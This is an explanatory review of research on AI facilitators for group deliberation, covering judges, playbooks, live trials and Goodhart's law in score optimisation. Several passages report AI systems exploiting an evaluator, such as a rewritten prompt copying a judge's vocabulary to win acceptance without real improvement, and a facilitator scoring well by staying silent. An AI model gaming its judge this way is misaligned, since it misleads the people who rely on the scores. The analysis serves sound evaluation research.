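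6. A further model decided whether each cited rule had helped, done harm or made no difference. The system removed rules with a record of doing more harm than good, along with any that the facilitator hadn't cited for five rounds.

None of these steps changed the facilitator model's weights. A new playbook carried forward even if it lost most of its comparisons, so the judge influenced the playbook only through the removal of rules and the lessons for the next round.

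Assessing each rule separately addresses a version of the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning. If every cited rule shared the blame for a bad decision, a rule about handling insults would look harmful because the facilitator used it in difficult conversations. When Liu and colleagues tried both methods on the same evidence, 27 of 38 citations were blamed when rules shared the verdict, and five when each rule was assessed separately. Over the 30 rounds, the curator created 109 rules, of which 53 survived.

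### Making the judge agree with people

The first version of the judge agreed poorly with people. Its Cohen's kappa was only 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers used this judge for learning, its bias added a rule to the playbook, endorsed by no human annotator, that the facilitator must speak after a fixed number of participants' messages.

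To improve the judge, the researchers asked 20 people to vote on 50 decisions. Each person voted on ten, so every decision received four votes. For each decision, the annotators saw the conversation up to that moment and chose which of two possible reactions they preferred. Their notes and votes suggested that they first considered how the discussion was going, and only then what the facilitator should do.

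The revised judge follows the same order. It first classifies the conversation as productive, shallow, confused, stalled, unproductive or settled, and quotes the messages that support this. It then scores each reaction's timing from 1 to 5 according to what that situation needs. For example, a productive exchange needs room to continue, while a string of one-word agreements needs a question about people's reasons.

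Messages also get a score for content, which starts at 5. A message that misdescribes the discussion can get no more than 2, and one that takes a side or announces a decision the group hasn't made can get no more than 3. The overall score for a message is the average of timing and content, while silence is scored on timing alone. A facilitator that speaks at the ideal moment but wrongly says that everyone has agreed would therefore get at most (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5, which is lower than a silence that scored 4 for timing.

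With these changes, kappa rose to 0.70. The judge matched the annotators' collective verdict on 80% of the decisions, and all ten mismatches were on decisions that had split the annotators two against two. It matched individual votes 66% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 47% of the time.

This is good agreement for such a subjective task, but the researchers measured it on the same 50 decisions they had studied to revise the judge, so it may be lower on new ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge of code quality that exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The comparison is imperfect because another model supplied most of the reference scores in the full set.

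The annotators were also outsiders reading part of a transcript. Their agreement with the judge shows that the judge can predict what an observer would prefer at a given moment, but it doesn't show whether the judge can predict how participants would feel at the end of the conversation.

### Results on recorded conversations

For the final test, Liu and colleagues took 736 moments from the 87 test conversations. The expert facilitator had spoken at half of them and stayed silent at the other half. In one negotiation, all three people favoured a three-way split within the first minute, and the expert facilitator pointed out that $10 doesn't divide equally into whole dollars, so one person would have to get $4. At each moment, the researchers gave the model the learned playbook and asked what it would have done, and the judge compared its reaction with the expert's. They then moved to the next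 moment in the original conversation, so the learned facilitator never had to deal with the results of its own choices.

The learned playbook had a win rate of 61.4%, where 50% would mean parity with the experts. If this rate counts a tie as half a win, as is usual, there were 274 outright wins, about 356 ties and about 106 losses. The win rate was higher at moments when the expert had spoken (66.9%) than when the expert had been silent (56.0%).

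The researchers also tried other settings, such as different models for the reflectors and curator, and chose the version with the highest win rate on these same test conversations. Choosing this way tends to inflate the chosen version's score a little. A larger model wrote somewhat better rules but reached a win rate of only 58.5%, though the researchers ran each version once.

Another comparison tested whether the participants' transcripts and questionnaires added anything to the judge's feedback. Learning from both gave a win rate of 51.6%, against 51.0% for learning from the judge alone, which is no meaningful difference. These runs used the judge before its revision. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the test also favours rules learned only from the judge, because the judge scores the results. It therefore can't show whether learning from participants' feedback produced a facilitator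 they would prefer.

### What the 53 rules say

Three of the playbook's rules, in paraphrase, are:

- If one participant has just put a question or proposal to another, wait 45 to 60 seconds before posting a summary or announcement, so that the other person can answer first.
- If only one participant remains, say who has left and explain how to finish.
- Don't offer sample figures when asking a group to work out the details, because they may influence the result.

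Rules about holding back accounted for the most wins, 134 of 274, mostly where the expert had spoken and the judge preferred silence. Rules about people leaving filled a gap in the expert prompts and won 63 of the 70 comparisons that had a winner. In total, 23 of the 53 rules had no counterpart in those prompts. The playbook fully covered only 10 of the experts' 97 separate instructions and partly covered another 37. The instructions it left out included the ten-minute limit and the requirement for whole dollars.

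The playbook is less clear about quick agreement. It has one rule to question agreement that comes without reasons, and another not to probe when a group converges quickly, freely and with enthusiasm. Three strangers who each type "sounds good" within a minute could fit either description. Liu and colleagues found that the learned facilitator sometimes accepted a rapid consensus that the judge would have questioned.

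### The live test

The researchers then ran the learned facilitator with 462 new participants in 154 groups, using the same tasks and questionnaires as before. This produced 462 conversations. Ratings in the table are from 1 to 5, and a p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

| Measure | Expert prompts | Learned playbook | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger (lower is better) | 1.60 | 1.42 | under 0.001 |
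| Comfortable speaking | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
| Psychological safety | 4.62 | 4.67 | 0.057 |
| Felt heard | 4.35 | 4.40 | 0.20 |
| Discussion was engaging and productive | 4.09 | 4.07 | 0.75 |
| Facilitator made the discussion more productive | 3.96 | 3.66 | under 0.001 |
| Satisfied with the facilitator | 4.20 | 4.03 | under 0.001 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% | 0.27 |
| Negotiations that reached a deal | 90.3% | 89.6% | 0.85 |
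| Deals with a valid split | 84.6% | 76.8% | 0.11 |
| Facilitator's messages per conversation | 5.31 | 4.00 | under 0.001 |
| Facilitator's words per conversation | 202.7 | 143.8 | under 0.001 |

The fall in friction is the clearest benefit. It fits how participants described the facilitators: the expert one as rushed and pushy, the learned one as patient and neutral. Psychological safety, the study's main measure, barely moved, though it had little room to rise from 4.62. Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings of their experience, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of fairness.

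The GUIDE study concludes that the learned facilitator preserved all task outcomes. The evidence is too weak to show this, because a real difference can fail to reach significance when a study has too few groups. With these numbers, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement on a charity runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 4, and the interval for valid splits runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 2.

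Invalid splits that left money unclaimed, such as three people taking $3 each from $10, rose from 3 out of 130 to 12 out of 138. Splits that added up to more than the available money were about as common as before. The increase could be due to chance, since the researchers tested seven outcomes and the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for that. A real increase is plausible, however, because the expert facilitator often caught such errors by speaking up. The learned rule against offering sample figures may also have discouraged the kind of hint the expert gave in the $10 negotiation.

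Anyone reading the playbook would probably have missed this problem, because one of its rules tells the facilitator to check every agreement against the task's requirements and correct errors immediately. The facilitator rarely did so. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) makes the general point that people can read a prompt and still struggle to predict the behaviour it will produce. A system with frozen weights can also still exploit a judge. In one of Wahi's systems, a rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, although the system got no better at finding defects.

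### Good silences can add up to a bad facilitator

The judge preferred the learned facilitator, but participants rated it lower than the expert one. Part of this gap arose because people in the second study were more sceptical of AI facilitators before any discussion than those in the first, with an average attitude of 3.93 compared with 4.10. After the researchers adjusted for this difference, the gaps in satisfaction and comfort with the facilitator were no longer significant.

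The productivity result depends on how the study adjusts for people's expectations. The main method subtracts each person's earlier expectation from their later rating, which shrinks the gap from 0.30 points to a non-significant 0.09. This assumes that someone who starts out one point more sceptical will give a rating one point lower. When the relationship was estimated from the data instead, a one-point difference in expectation went with a difference of only 0.44 points in the rating. Adjusting by that amount left a significant gap of about 0.2 points (p = 0.003). The second method assumes less, and its result suggests that people did find the quieter facilitator less useful.

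Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the judge assessing each moment separately. It could therefore favour silence every time without accounting for the effect of ten silences in a row. A participant might agree that the facilitator was right not to interrupt at minutes two, four and six, but still wonder at the end what purpose it had served.

The test also made silence a safe choice. If both facilitators stayed silent, the system recorded a tie without consulting the judge, so a facilitator that never spoke would tie at all 368 moments when the expert had been silent. It would match the expert overall if the judge preferred silence to the expert's message at half of the other 368 moments.

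Participants who expected to like an AI facilitator but rated it poorly afterwards fit this explanation. In the first study, they heard from the facilitator more than usual and reported more friction. In the second, their facilitator posted 3.5 messages on average, compared with 4.1 for participants whose positive expectations held up. The right amount of facilitation may lie in between, though these figures don't prove it, because a facilitator may speak less in groups that are already going badly for other reasons.

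Learning some restraint was probably still useful. According to *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026), a survey by Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos found that human experts were more cautious about intervening in online discussions than language models were. A judge that agrees with people should therefore push a model to speak less, but a series of separate comparisons cannot show when the model is speaking little enough.

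Liu and colleagues advise researchers to report how often a facilitator acts as well as how often it wins comparisons. For example, they might report that a new facilitator won 61% of comparisons but spoke at 20% of the test moments, while the old one spoke at 50% (the last two figures are invented). A developer who saw this would know to test whether people wanted a facilitator that quiet. How often a facilitator speaks wouldn't show how often it should, but it is very easy to calculate.

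### What the comparison leaves open

The live results compare two separate studies. The researchers did not randomly assign groups to the expert or learned facilitator, so differences between the two samples could explain some of the changes, including the fall in friction. They checked that the tasks, payments and questionnaires matched, which rules out many other explanations. But the samples differed in their attitude to AI, and may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

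The study also provides little evidence about the quality of anyone's reasoning. The policy discussion was the task most like public deliberation, but it produced no group decision to evaluate. Its main objective measure was the number of substantive messages per person, which was 6.14 with the expert facilitator and 5.86 with the learned one. Like the bonus rule, this count is only a proxy for engagement. The researchers didn't use a measure such as the DQI or DRI, so their results can't show whether participants gave better reasons or understood one another's views better.

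The GUIDE study also had no group without a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues included such groups in a similar charity task and found that AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. The comparison is especially important for GUIDE because its facilitator's most successful lesson was to say less. Without a group that had no facilitator, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from well-chosen messages and how much from leaving people alone.

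## What trials with live groups have found

Unlike the GUIDE study, several recent trials compared groups with AI help to groups without it. Most of these trials measured several things, such as what people said, who said it, what the group decided and how people felt afterwards, so their results can show whether these measures rise together.

Most of the AI systems in these trials were general-purpose models following written prompts, not models trained on a discussion quality score. So the trials show how the measures relate when nobody is optimising any of them, but not what would happen to the other measures if a developer trained a facilitator to raise one.

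### More information, but no better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave a hidden-profile task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had five decision-makers, who had ten minutes of text chat to choose which of three fictional cities should host an international sporting event. With each advantage counted as +1 and each drawback as −1, the ten facts about each city gave Eldoron a score of 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers divided the facts so that Myloria looked best to every member, scoring 3 on the facts any one person could see, while Eldoron scored 1 or 2.

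The researchers randomly assigned about 70 groups to each of four conditions: no help, a single message at the start reminding people that they might hold different information, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The core instructions for both kinds of facilitator were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep a running tally of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

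| Share of groups in which... | No help | Message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| the facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| the group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups helped by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, a moderate to large effect of 0.61 standard deviations, without sending more messages. Most of the gain seems to have come from quiet members, since the least active person in each group contributed more new facts while the most active contributed about the same number. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages ("Red, we haven't heard from you"), while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. GPT-4o also counted the facts, so the gain may be overstated if its prompting led people to state facts more explicitly, which could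 make them easier to detect.

The decisions did not improve. The differences in the last row of the table are not statistically significant, and a rough 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o compared with no help runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 6. The middle row helps explain the lack of improvement. With no help, 60% of groups mentioned facts that favoured Eldoron on a simple count, but only about half that many chose it. GPT-4o drew out more facts, but this raised the share of groups whose facts favoured Eldoron only to 63%, and groups still didn't follow the count.

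Groups also weighed the facts unevenly. Each extra point for Eldoron among the facts they mentioned was associated with about 48% higher odds of choosing it over Myloria, while each extra point for Myloria was associated with about 52% lower odds of choosing Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people stayed attached to the city they had favoured at the start. But counting points is not the only reasonable way to decide, because a group might sensibly care more about the weather than about friendly residents.

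In the surveys, people gave similar ratings for workload, productivity, their own contribution and their influence on the decision in all four conditions. More members contributed facts when GPT-4o facilitated, but people did not feel more able to contribute. They rated GPT-4o higher than the human facilitators for drawing out information and summarising, but also found it more distracting. Some liked being called on by name, while others felt pressured. The human facilitators were ordinary participants whose messages averaged nine words, so the comparison is weak evidence about trained professionals.

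### More correct decisions, or more agreement?

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a much better result from a similar task. They asked 414 people in 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching and citations, rated average, good or exceptional. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four and the other two had three each. All three group members saw the same four attributes for each candidate, and each member also saw two that nobody else could see.

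A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, each member had an individual facilitator whose messages only that member saw, and the remaining groups had one shared facilitator. All the facilitators used GPT-5. When someone posted a message, the model rated from 0 to 100 how helpful each of three interventions would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's-advocate argument for another candidate. If the highest rating was above 70, the system wrote the top-rated intervention, but discarded it if anyone had posted while it was writing.

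The share of groups that voted unanimously for the best candidate rose from 32.6% without a facilitator to 56.5% with either kind. Members of facilitated groups also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice of candidate.

These two results are connected because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A. A facilitator could therefore raise the score just by making groups more likely to agree. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous voting imply the following numbers of groups, out of 46 in each condition.

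| Final vote | No facilitator | Individual facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Facilitation cut the number of split votes by more than half. Among the groups that agreed, the share that chose the best candidate hardly changed. It was 65% without a facilitator, 70% with individual facilitators and 68% with a shared one. The number of groups that agreed on the wrong candidate rose slightly.

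The gain still has some value. A hiring committee has to reach a decision, and about three-quarters of the additional agreements were on the best candidate, compared with about a third if the facilitators had pushed divided groups towards a candidate at random. But the figures are stronger evidence that facilitation helped groups reach agreement than that it improved their judgement once they agreed.

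The evidence on information sharing is mixed. Candidate A had six attributes that only one member could see. On average, groups mentioned 1.7 of them without a facilitator, 1.9 with individual facilitators and 2.3 with a shared one. Only the shared facilitator made a significant difference compared with no facilitation. Two or more members could see that A was ahead, given their own information and what others had said, in 13 groups with individual facilitators and 18 groups without a facilitator. Yet the groups without a facilitator cast far fewer correct votes, so better sharing can't explain the gain from individual facilitators.

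Córdova and colleagues suggest that the individual messages may have helped people take in facts that went against their first impression. A simpler possibility is that the messages made people more willing to go along with the others. The study can't separate these explanations.

Groups in all three conditions sent a similar number of messages and shared the talking about equally. Participants gave similar ratings for workload and for how well the group had pooled information and respected its members. They preferred the shared facilitator to the individual ones on seven of eight questions, but groups made the same number of correct decisions with either kind.

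### Why the two hidden-profile studies disagree

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Córdova and colleagues found a gain of 24 percentage points, while the confidence interval for the city task excludes gains above about 6 points.

How each study counted success probably explains some of it. In the city task, a group's choice was whatever most of its members reported afterwards. Everyone reported the same city in 254 of the 281 groups, so there were few divided groups for a facilitator to bring together. In the hiring task, half of the groups without a facilitator ended with a split vote, which counted as a failure even if two of the three members had chosen the best candidate.

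The city task was also harder. All five members began with a reason to prefer the same wrong city, so a group could agree within a minute and see no reason to look further. In the hiring task, each of the three members had information favouring a different candidate, one of whom was the best. One member therefore had a reason to argue for the right answer from the start, and the disagreement gave everyone a reason to share what they knew. The hiring task also had an explicit rule for choosing, and each member earned $1.50 if the group chose correctly. Participants in the city task had to judge how much each fact mattered, and their pay didn't depend on their choice.

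The facilitators differed too. GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o, sent a message when it judged that one would help, while GPT-4o sent one every 90 seconds. GPT-5 could also argue against an emerging favourite, and the city groups seem to have failed because their favourites went unchallenged. GPT-4o encouraged people to contribute facts but had no instruction to challenge how they used them.

The shared facilitator in the hiring task had another advantage. Its instructions included a list that the chair of an ordinary meeting rarely has, showing which attributes each member could see, though not the ratings. It could therefore ask the right person about a candidate's teaching. Its summaries also grouped each candidate's attributes by rating and counted the exceptional ones, which was much of the arithmetic the decision required.

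Group size may also matter, because three people can reach unanimity more easily than five, and a nudge to one person reaches a third of the group instead of a fifth. No experiment has varied these features one at a time. A direct test would use the hiring study's facilitator in the city task, with the software and data that Alsobay and colleagues have released. Until someone runs that test, the gain in the hiring task is weak evidence that newer models have solved the problem of groups ignoring information available to them.

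### Steering a group without changing how much it agrees

When a task has a right answer, it is fairly easy to tell whether a facilitator's influence helped. The task in the charity study by Parisi and colleagues had no right answer, and the facilitator changed what groups decided in a way that a measure of agreement could not detect.

Across two experiments, 879 participants in groups of three helped allocate $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it for five minutes and then divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the final donations.

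One experiment, with 68 groups, compared three models following the same short prompt. The other, with 225 groups, used Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compared having no facilitator, a facilitator that mainly summarised, and a facilitator that watched for problems such as one person dominating. Every group tried all three conditions in random order.

On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points in discussions without a facilitator, 31.8 with the facilitator that summarised and 26.4 with the one that watched for problems. None of these differences is statistically significant. The facilitators had little room to increase agreement, because at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete agreement.

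The money was nonetheless divided differently. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the facilitator that watched for problems than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarised. If a charity would otherwise have received a third of the budget, losing 5.5 points would cut its share by about a sixth. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities, but both differences had p-values below 0.001, so testing many charities is unlikely to explain them.

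The transcripts suggest how this can happen. Facilitators often repeated the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. If someone tentatively writes "maybe 50/50/0?" and the facilitator restates it as a proposal to give half each to two charities and nothing to the third, the group has a definite figure to react to, and the next suggestions may be small changes to it. In one published transcript, a Gemini facilitator consolidated the group's preferences into this split. The summarising facilitator was instructed not to suggest amounts or introduce ideas of its own, but a facilitator can follow those instructions and still influence a group by repeating one person's figure.

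This explanation comes from reading the conversations, not from an experiment on repetition, and it doesn't explain why this particular charity lost out. The shift isn't necessarily bad, because a facilitator that encourages people to think again should sometimes change their minds. But nobody had decided that the facilitator should move money away from one charity, and an organiser who looked only at agreement would not have known about the shift.

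### Feeling included without more equal participation

Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator. Of those who liked the summarising facilitator best, 90 wrote comments about inclusiveness, as did 106 of those who preferred the one that watched for problems. The other measures don't show the same benefit. The average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. Inequality, measured as the variance in how many messages each member sent, was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the other.

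Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which may be slightly too strong. People may feel included because a facilitator acknowledges what they wrote, which a count of messages can't measure. But if acknowledgement was the benefit, the rating for feeling heard should have risen too, and it didn't. In the city task, by contrast, more members contributed but nobody felt more able to. In both studies, participants' impressions were a poor guide to who took part.

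The results for reasoning were similar. Among people who preferred the facilitator that watched for problems, 134 praised its questions, and one wrote that they "prompted us to think deeper". But participants used words such as "because", "therefore" and "think" an average of 2.68 times each, compared with 2.80 without a facilitator. This measure is crude, since people can give reasons without those words, but it doesn't support the claim that the questions led people to explain themselves more.

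Participants also seemed to like facilitators that wrote a lot. In the comparison of models, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion and Gemini 539, while the three participants together wrote 100 to 116. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote 226 words, and its groups wrote slightly more themselves. People preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini to Haiku, although Haiku's groups moved at least as far towards agreement. The models differ in more than length, so this doesn't prove that people liked them for writing more, but it fits GUIDE's live test, in which participants found the quieter facilitator less useful.

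Parisi and colleagues argue that the usual training on individual users' preferences rewards facilitators that seem effective, whether or not the group does better. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They also note that a facilitator trained on group outcomes might behave differently.

### Preparing people before they talk

None of those trials scored transcripts with an established index of deliberation quality. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did use an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) as its main outcome. However, its AI talked to each participant alone before the discussion and never joined it, so the AI was not a facilitator.

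The trial involved 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group considered one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes talking to a model called Gemma, which helped them set out their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. All the groups then had ten minutes to discuss their policy without AI.

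Groups that had prepared with Gemma scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the DQI than the control groups, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone in writing. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference. The benefit appeared in groups whose members had started on opposite sides (0.38) but not in groups without opposing views (0.04), although the latter estimate comes from only 88 groups and is imprecise.

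The practical effect is modest. Each message's score is the sum of seven category scores, and the average rose by 0.23 points, equivalent to about one message in four gaining one point in one category. No single category improved significantly compared with the control groups. The largest gains were in respect for counterarguments (0.08 points), justification (0.06) and constructive proposals (0.05).

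### How far to trust the automated DQI score

Gemma also scored the transcripts. Li and colleagues ran it three times on every message, and the group averages correlated at about 0.95 between runs. This shows that the scorer is stable, but not that it is unbiased. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro score the same messages, and its group averages correlated at 0.88 with Gemma's.

Three human raters scored each of 108 messages for comparison with Gemma's scores. The raters and Gemma agreed on whether a message was about the policy in 93.5% of cases. For the 89 messages that both considered relevant, their total scores had a correlation of 0.70, but were identical for only 15% of messages and within one point for 48%.

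Agreement between people and Gemma varied a lot by category. The correlation was 0.74 for justification, 0.49 for respect for counterarguments and only 0.05 for respect for groups, although people and Gemma gave the same respect-for-groups code to 73% of messages. A correlation can be low when nearly every message gets the same code, so the 0.05 is weaker evidence of poor coding than it seems. Respect for groups also added only 0.02 points to the overall gain. The moderate agreement on respect for counterarguments matters more, because that category accounted for about a third of the improvement.

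Averaging over a group's messages reduces random scoring errors, but it would not remove a systematic bias towards a certain style. Participants who had just spent seven minutes with Gemma may have picked up its way of balancing an argument, which Gemma might then score highly. One of them told the group, "I understand that this technology can be beneficial for law enforcement", before returning to concerns about privacy. The participant could have been seriously considering the other side, or repeating a polite formula learned from Gemma minutes earlier.

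Gemini's scores provide some reassurance, but Google developed both Gemini and Gemma, so the two models may share biases. People checked only 36 messages from each condition, too few to show whether Gemma scored some conditions more generously than people would. A stronger test would have people score whole discussions without knowing how the participants had prepared, and compare the conditions using those scores.

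The surveys give the result limited support. Immediately after talking to Gemma, people reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than the control group did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by the end of the group discussion. Participants' views changed by about the same total amount in all three conditions, but for those who had talked to Gemma, more of the change came before they met their group. Talking to Gemma may therefore have led people to do some thinking before the discussion that they would otherwise have done during it.

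Among people who wrote alone, 42% admitted that they lacked some knowledge about the policy, compared with 22% of those who talked to Gemma. People who made such admissions went on to score slightly lower for justification, and one reason may be that someone unsure of the facts offers fewer complete arguments. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge is useful in a discussion, but the DQI has no category for it. The link between these admissions and lower scores is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that higher DQI scores mean better thinking.

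### Building agreement or adding missing views

Facilitators can also work between rounds of discussion. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tests a method called Dynamic Deliberation. After each round, an AI drafts a consensus statement for participants to vote on and proposes points for the next round that would refine or extend their agreement. Participants then resume their discussion with a new question, whereas users of the Habermas Machine never talk to each other.

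The paper reports more nuanced conversations, and participants preferred both the conversations and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views. The abstract does not give the size of these effects. In The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), a researcher named Pei described the groups' final petitions as overwhelmingly positive and took this as a sign that AI facilitation can produce higher-quality results. But the charity study shows that approval is weak evidence of quality.

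Concentrating on areas of agreement can make people's views more extreme when most of the group already leans the same way. They may hear more arguments for the popular side, or move towards it to fit in. In *Consensus or Diversity*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI that adds missing views could prevent this in discussions of Dutch climate policy.

They compared two systems built on DeepSeek-V4. The consensus-seeking one summarised the discussion, identified common ground and suggested compromises. The perspective-adding one drew on a national survey of more than 12,000 people to find an outlook that nobody in the group had expressed. It then presented a short profile of someone with that outlook and argued from their point of view, using evidence from a prepared collection of documents. In a group that opposed compulsory home insulation, for example, it might introduce a tenant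 who could not afford to heat a draughty flat.

Sixteen master's students in four groups tried both systems, discussing home energy standards with one and offshore wind farms with the other. Most groups moved away from their initial leaning with the perspective-adding AI, while two of the four moved further toward it with the consensus-seeking AI. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy at the start.

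In questionnaires, participants said that the perspective-adding AI did more to help them understand other opinions, consider the public good and prevent a few people from dominating. They found the consensus-seeking AI better at identifying common ground, and saw no difference in how respectfully people treated one another.

Four groups are far too few to establish which approach works better, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement, since a group may have good reasons for a strong position. The study is more useful as an example of a trade-off, because a developer would have chosen a different system depending on whether they scored facilitators on common ground or on understanding of other views.

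### The trials side by side

The table compares the AI condition with no AI, except for the Dutch study, where it compares the perspective-adding system with the consensus-seeking one. "No clear change" means the study did not detect a difference, though the study may have been too small to detect one. A dash means there is no comparable result.

| Trial | Information and reasoning | Decisions and opinions | Equality of participation | Participants' views |
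|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues, GPT-4o | 2.9 more facts mentioned | No clear change in correct choices | All members contributed facts in 61% of groups, up from 39% | No clear change in ratings of the group |
| Córdova and colleagues, shared facilitator | 0.6 more unshared facts about the best candidate | Unanimous correct votes up from 32.6% to 56.5% | No clear change | No clear change in ratings of the process |
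| Córdova and colleagues, individual facilitators | No clear change in unshared facts | Same rise as with the shared facilitator | No clear change | No clear change in ratings of the process |
| Parisi and colleagues | Reasoning words about as common | No clear change in agreement; up to 5.5 points less for one charity | No clear change | Preferred a facilitator, but felt no more heard |
| Li and colleagues | DQI up by 0.31 standard deviations | Opinions moved by a similar total amount | – | No clear change in understanding of opponents after the discussion |
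| *Beyond Moderation* | More nuanced conversations | Participants preferred the outcomes | – | Preferred the conversations |
| Xia and colleagues | More new arguments, according to participants | More groups moved towards the middle | Less domination, according to participants | More satisfied |

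## Why a score stops tracking quality when it is optimised

Measures of discussion quality often failed to rise together in the live trials, even though nobody had trained a facilitator on any of them. Training on one of them can make them diverge further. A developer who selects for high scores tends to keep behaviour that the score overrates, so scoring errors accumulate in the finished facilitator.

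The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. Several central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities with a stable relationship to it, but in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording is too sweeping, because how much worse a score becomes as a measure depends on what kind of errors it makes and how hard someone optimises it.

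### A score as quality plus error

The simplest model of an imperfect score is:

score = quality + error

The error is everything that changes the score without improving the facilitator's reply, such as a judge's preference for long messages or a human coder's mistake.

Suppose a facilitator model drafts 100 replies at one point in the charity discussion, and a judge gives each a score equal to its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.5. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, or about 1.8 points.

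A developer who took the score of 3.5 at face value would think the reply twice as good as it is. Choosing it was still worthwhile, because replies picked at random have an average quality of 0, and even a perfect judge would have found one with a quality of only 2.5.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that when quality and error are independent and normal, quality's share of a high score equals, on average, its share of the total variance. If the error had four times the variance of quality, a fifth of the winning score would be quality. Choosing from more drafts would still help. If quality and error each had a variance of 1, the winner's average quality would rise from 1.8 with 100 drafts to 2.7 with 10,000.

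### Rare but very large errors

Suppose a second judge scores replies without error, except that it adds 10 points to the one in 1,000 that happens to contain a certain phrase. Replies with the phrase are no better or worse than the rest. The table gives the average quality of the winning reply under each judge.

| Number of drafts | Judge with ordinary errors | Judge with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
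| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The second judge is better with up to 100 drafts but much worse with 1,000. With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and that draft will almost certainly win. The winning score averages about 7.7, of which 6.3 is error. This judge would do better than the first on an ordinary accuracy test, because its scores correlate with quality at 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the first judge. A test on 50 replies would probably not include the phrase.

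A distribution has *heavy tails* when extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In the example, every large error is the same size, so with 10,000 drafts the judge would choose the best of about ten overrated replies, and quality would recover slightly. Under a true heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, a larger search keeps finding larger errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when quality has a fixed range and the error in the score follows a power law, stricter selection first raises average quality, then lowers it back to what a random choice would give. A poor reply needs a bigger error than a good one to reach a very high score, but under a power law, replies that needed a bigger error tend to overshoot that score by more. The very highest scores therefore go disproportionately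 to poor replies. With exponential errors, which have thinner tails, average quality levels off instead of falling.

They also offer a rough guide to how selective a developer can safely be when errors have heavy tails. A developer can safely use a score that has a correlation of 0.99 with quality to pick out the top 14% of options. Picking out the top 1%, which is about as selective as choosing the best of 100 replies, would take a correlation of 0.99995. No automated discussion score comes close. The automated DQI in the self-reflection trial, for example, had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings. Yet the first judge in the table has a similar correlation and works well even with 1,000 drafts, so a developer can't judge from the correlation alone how hard it is safe to optimise a score.

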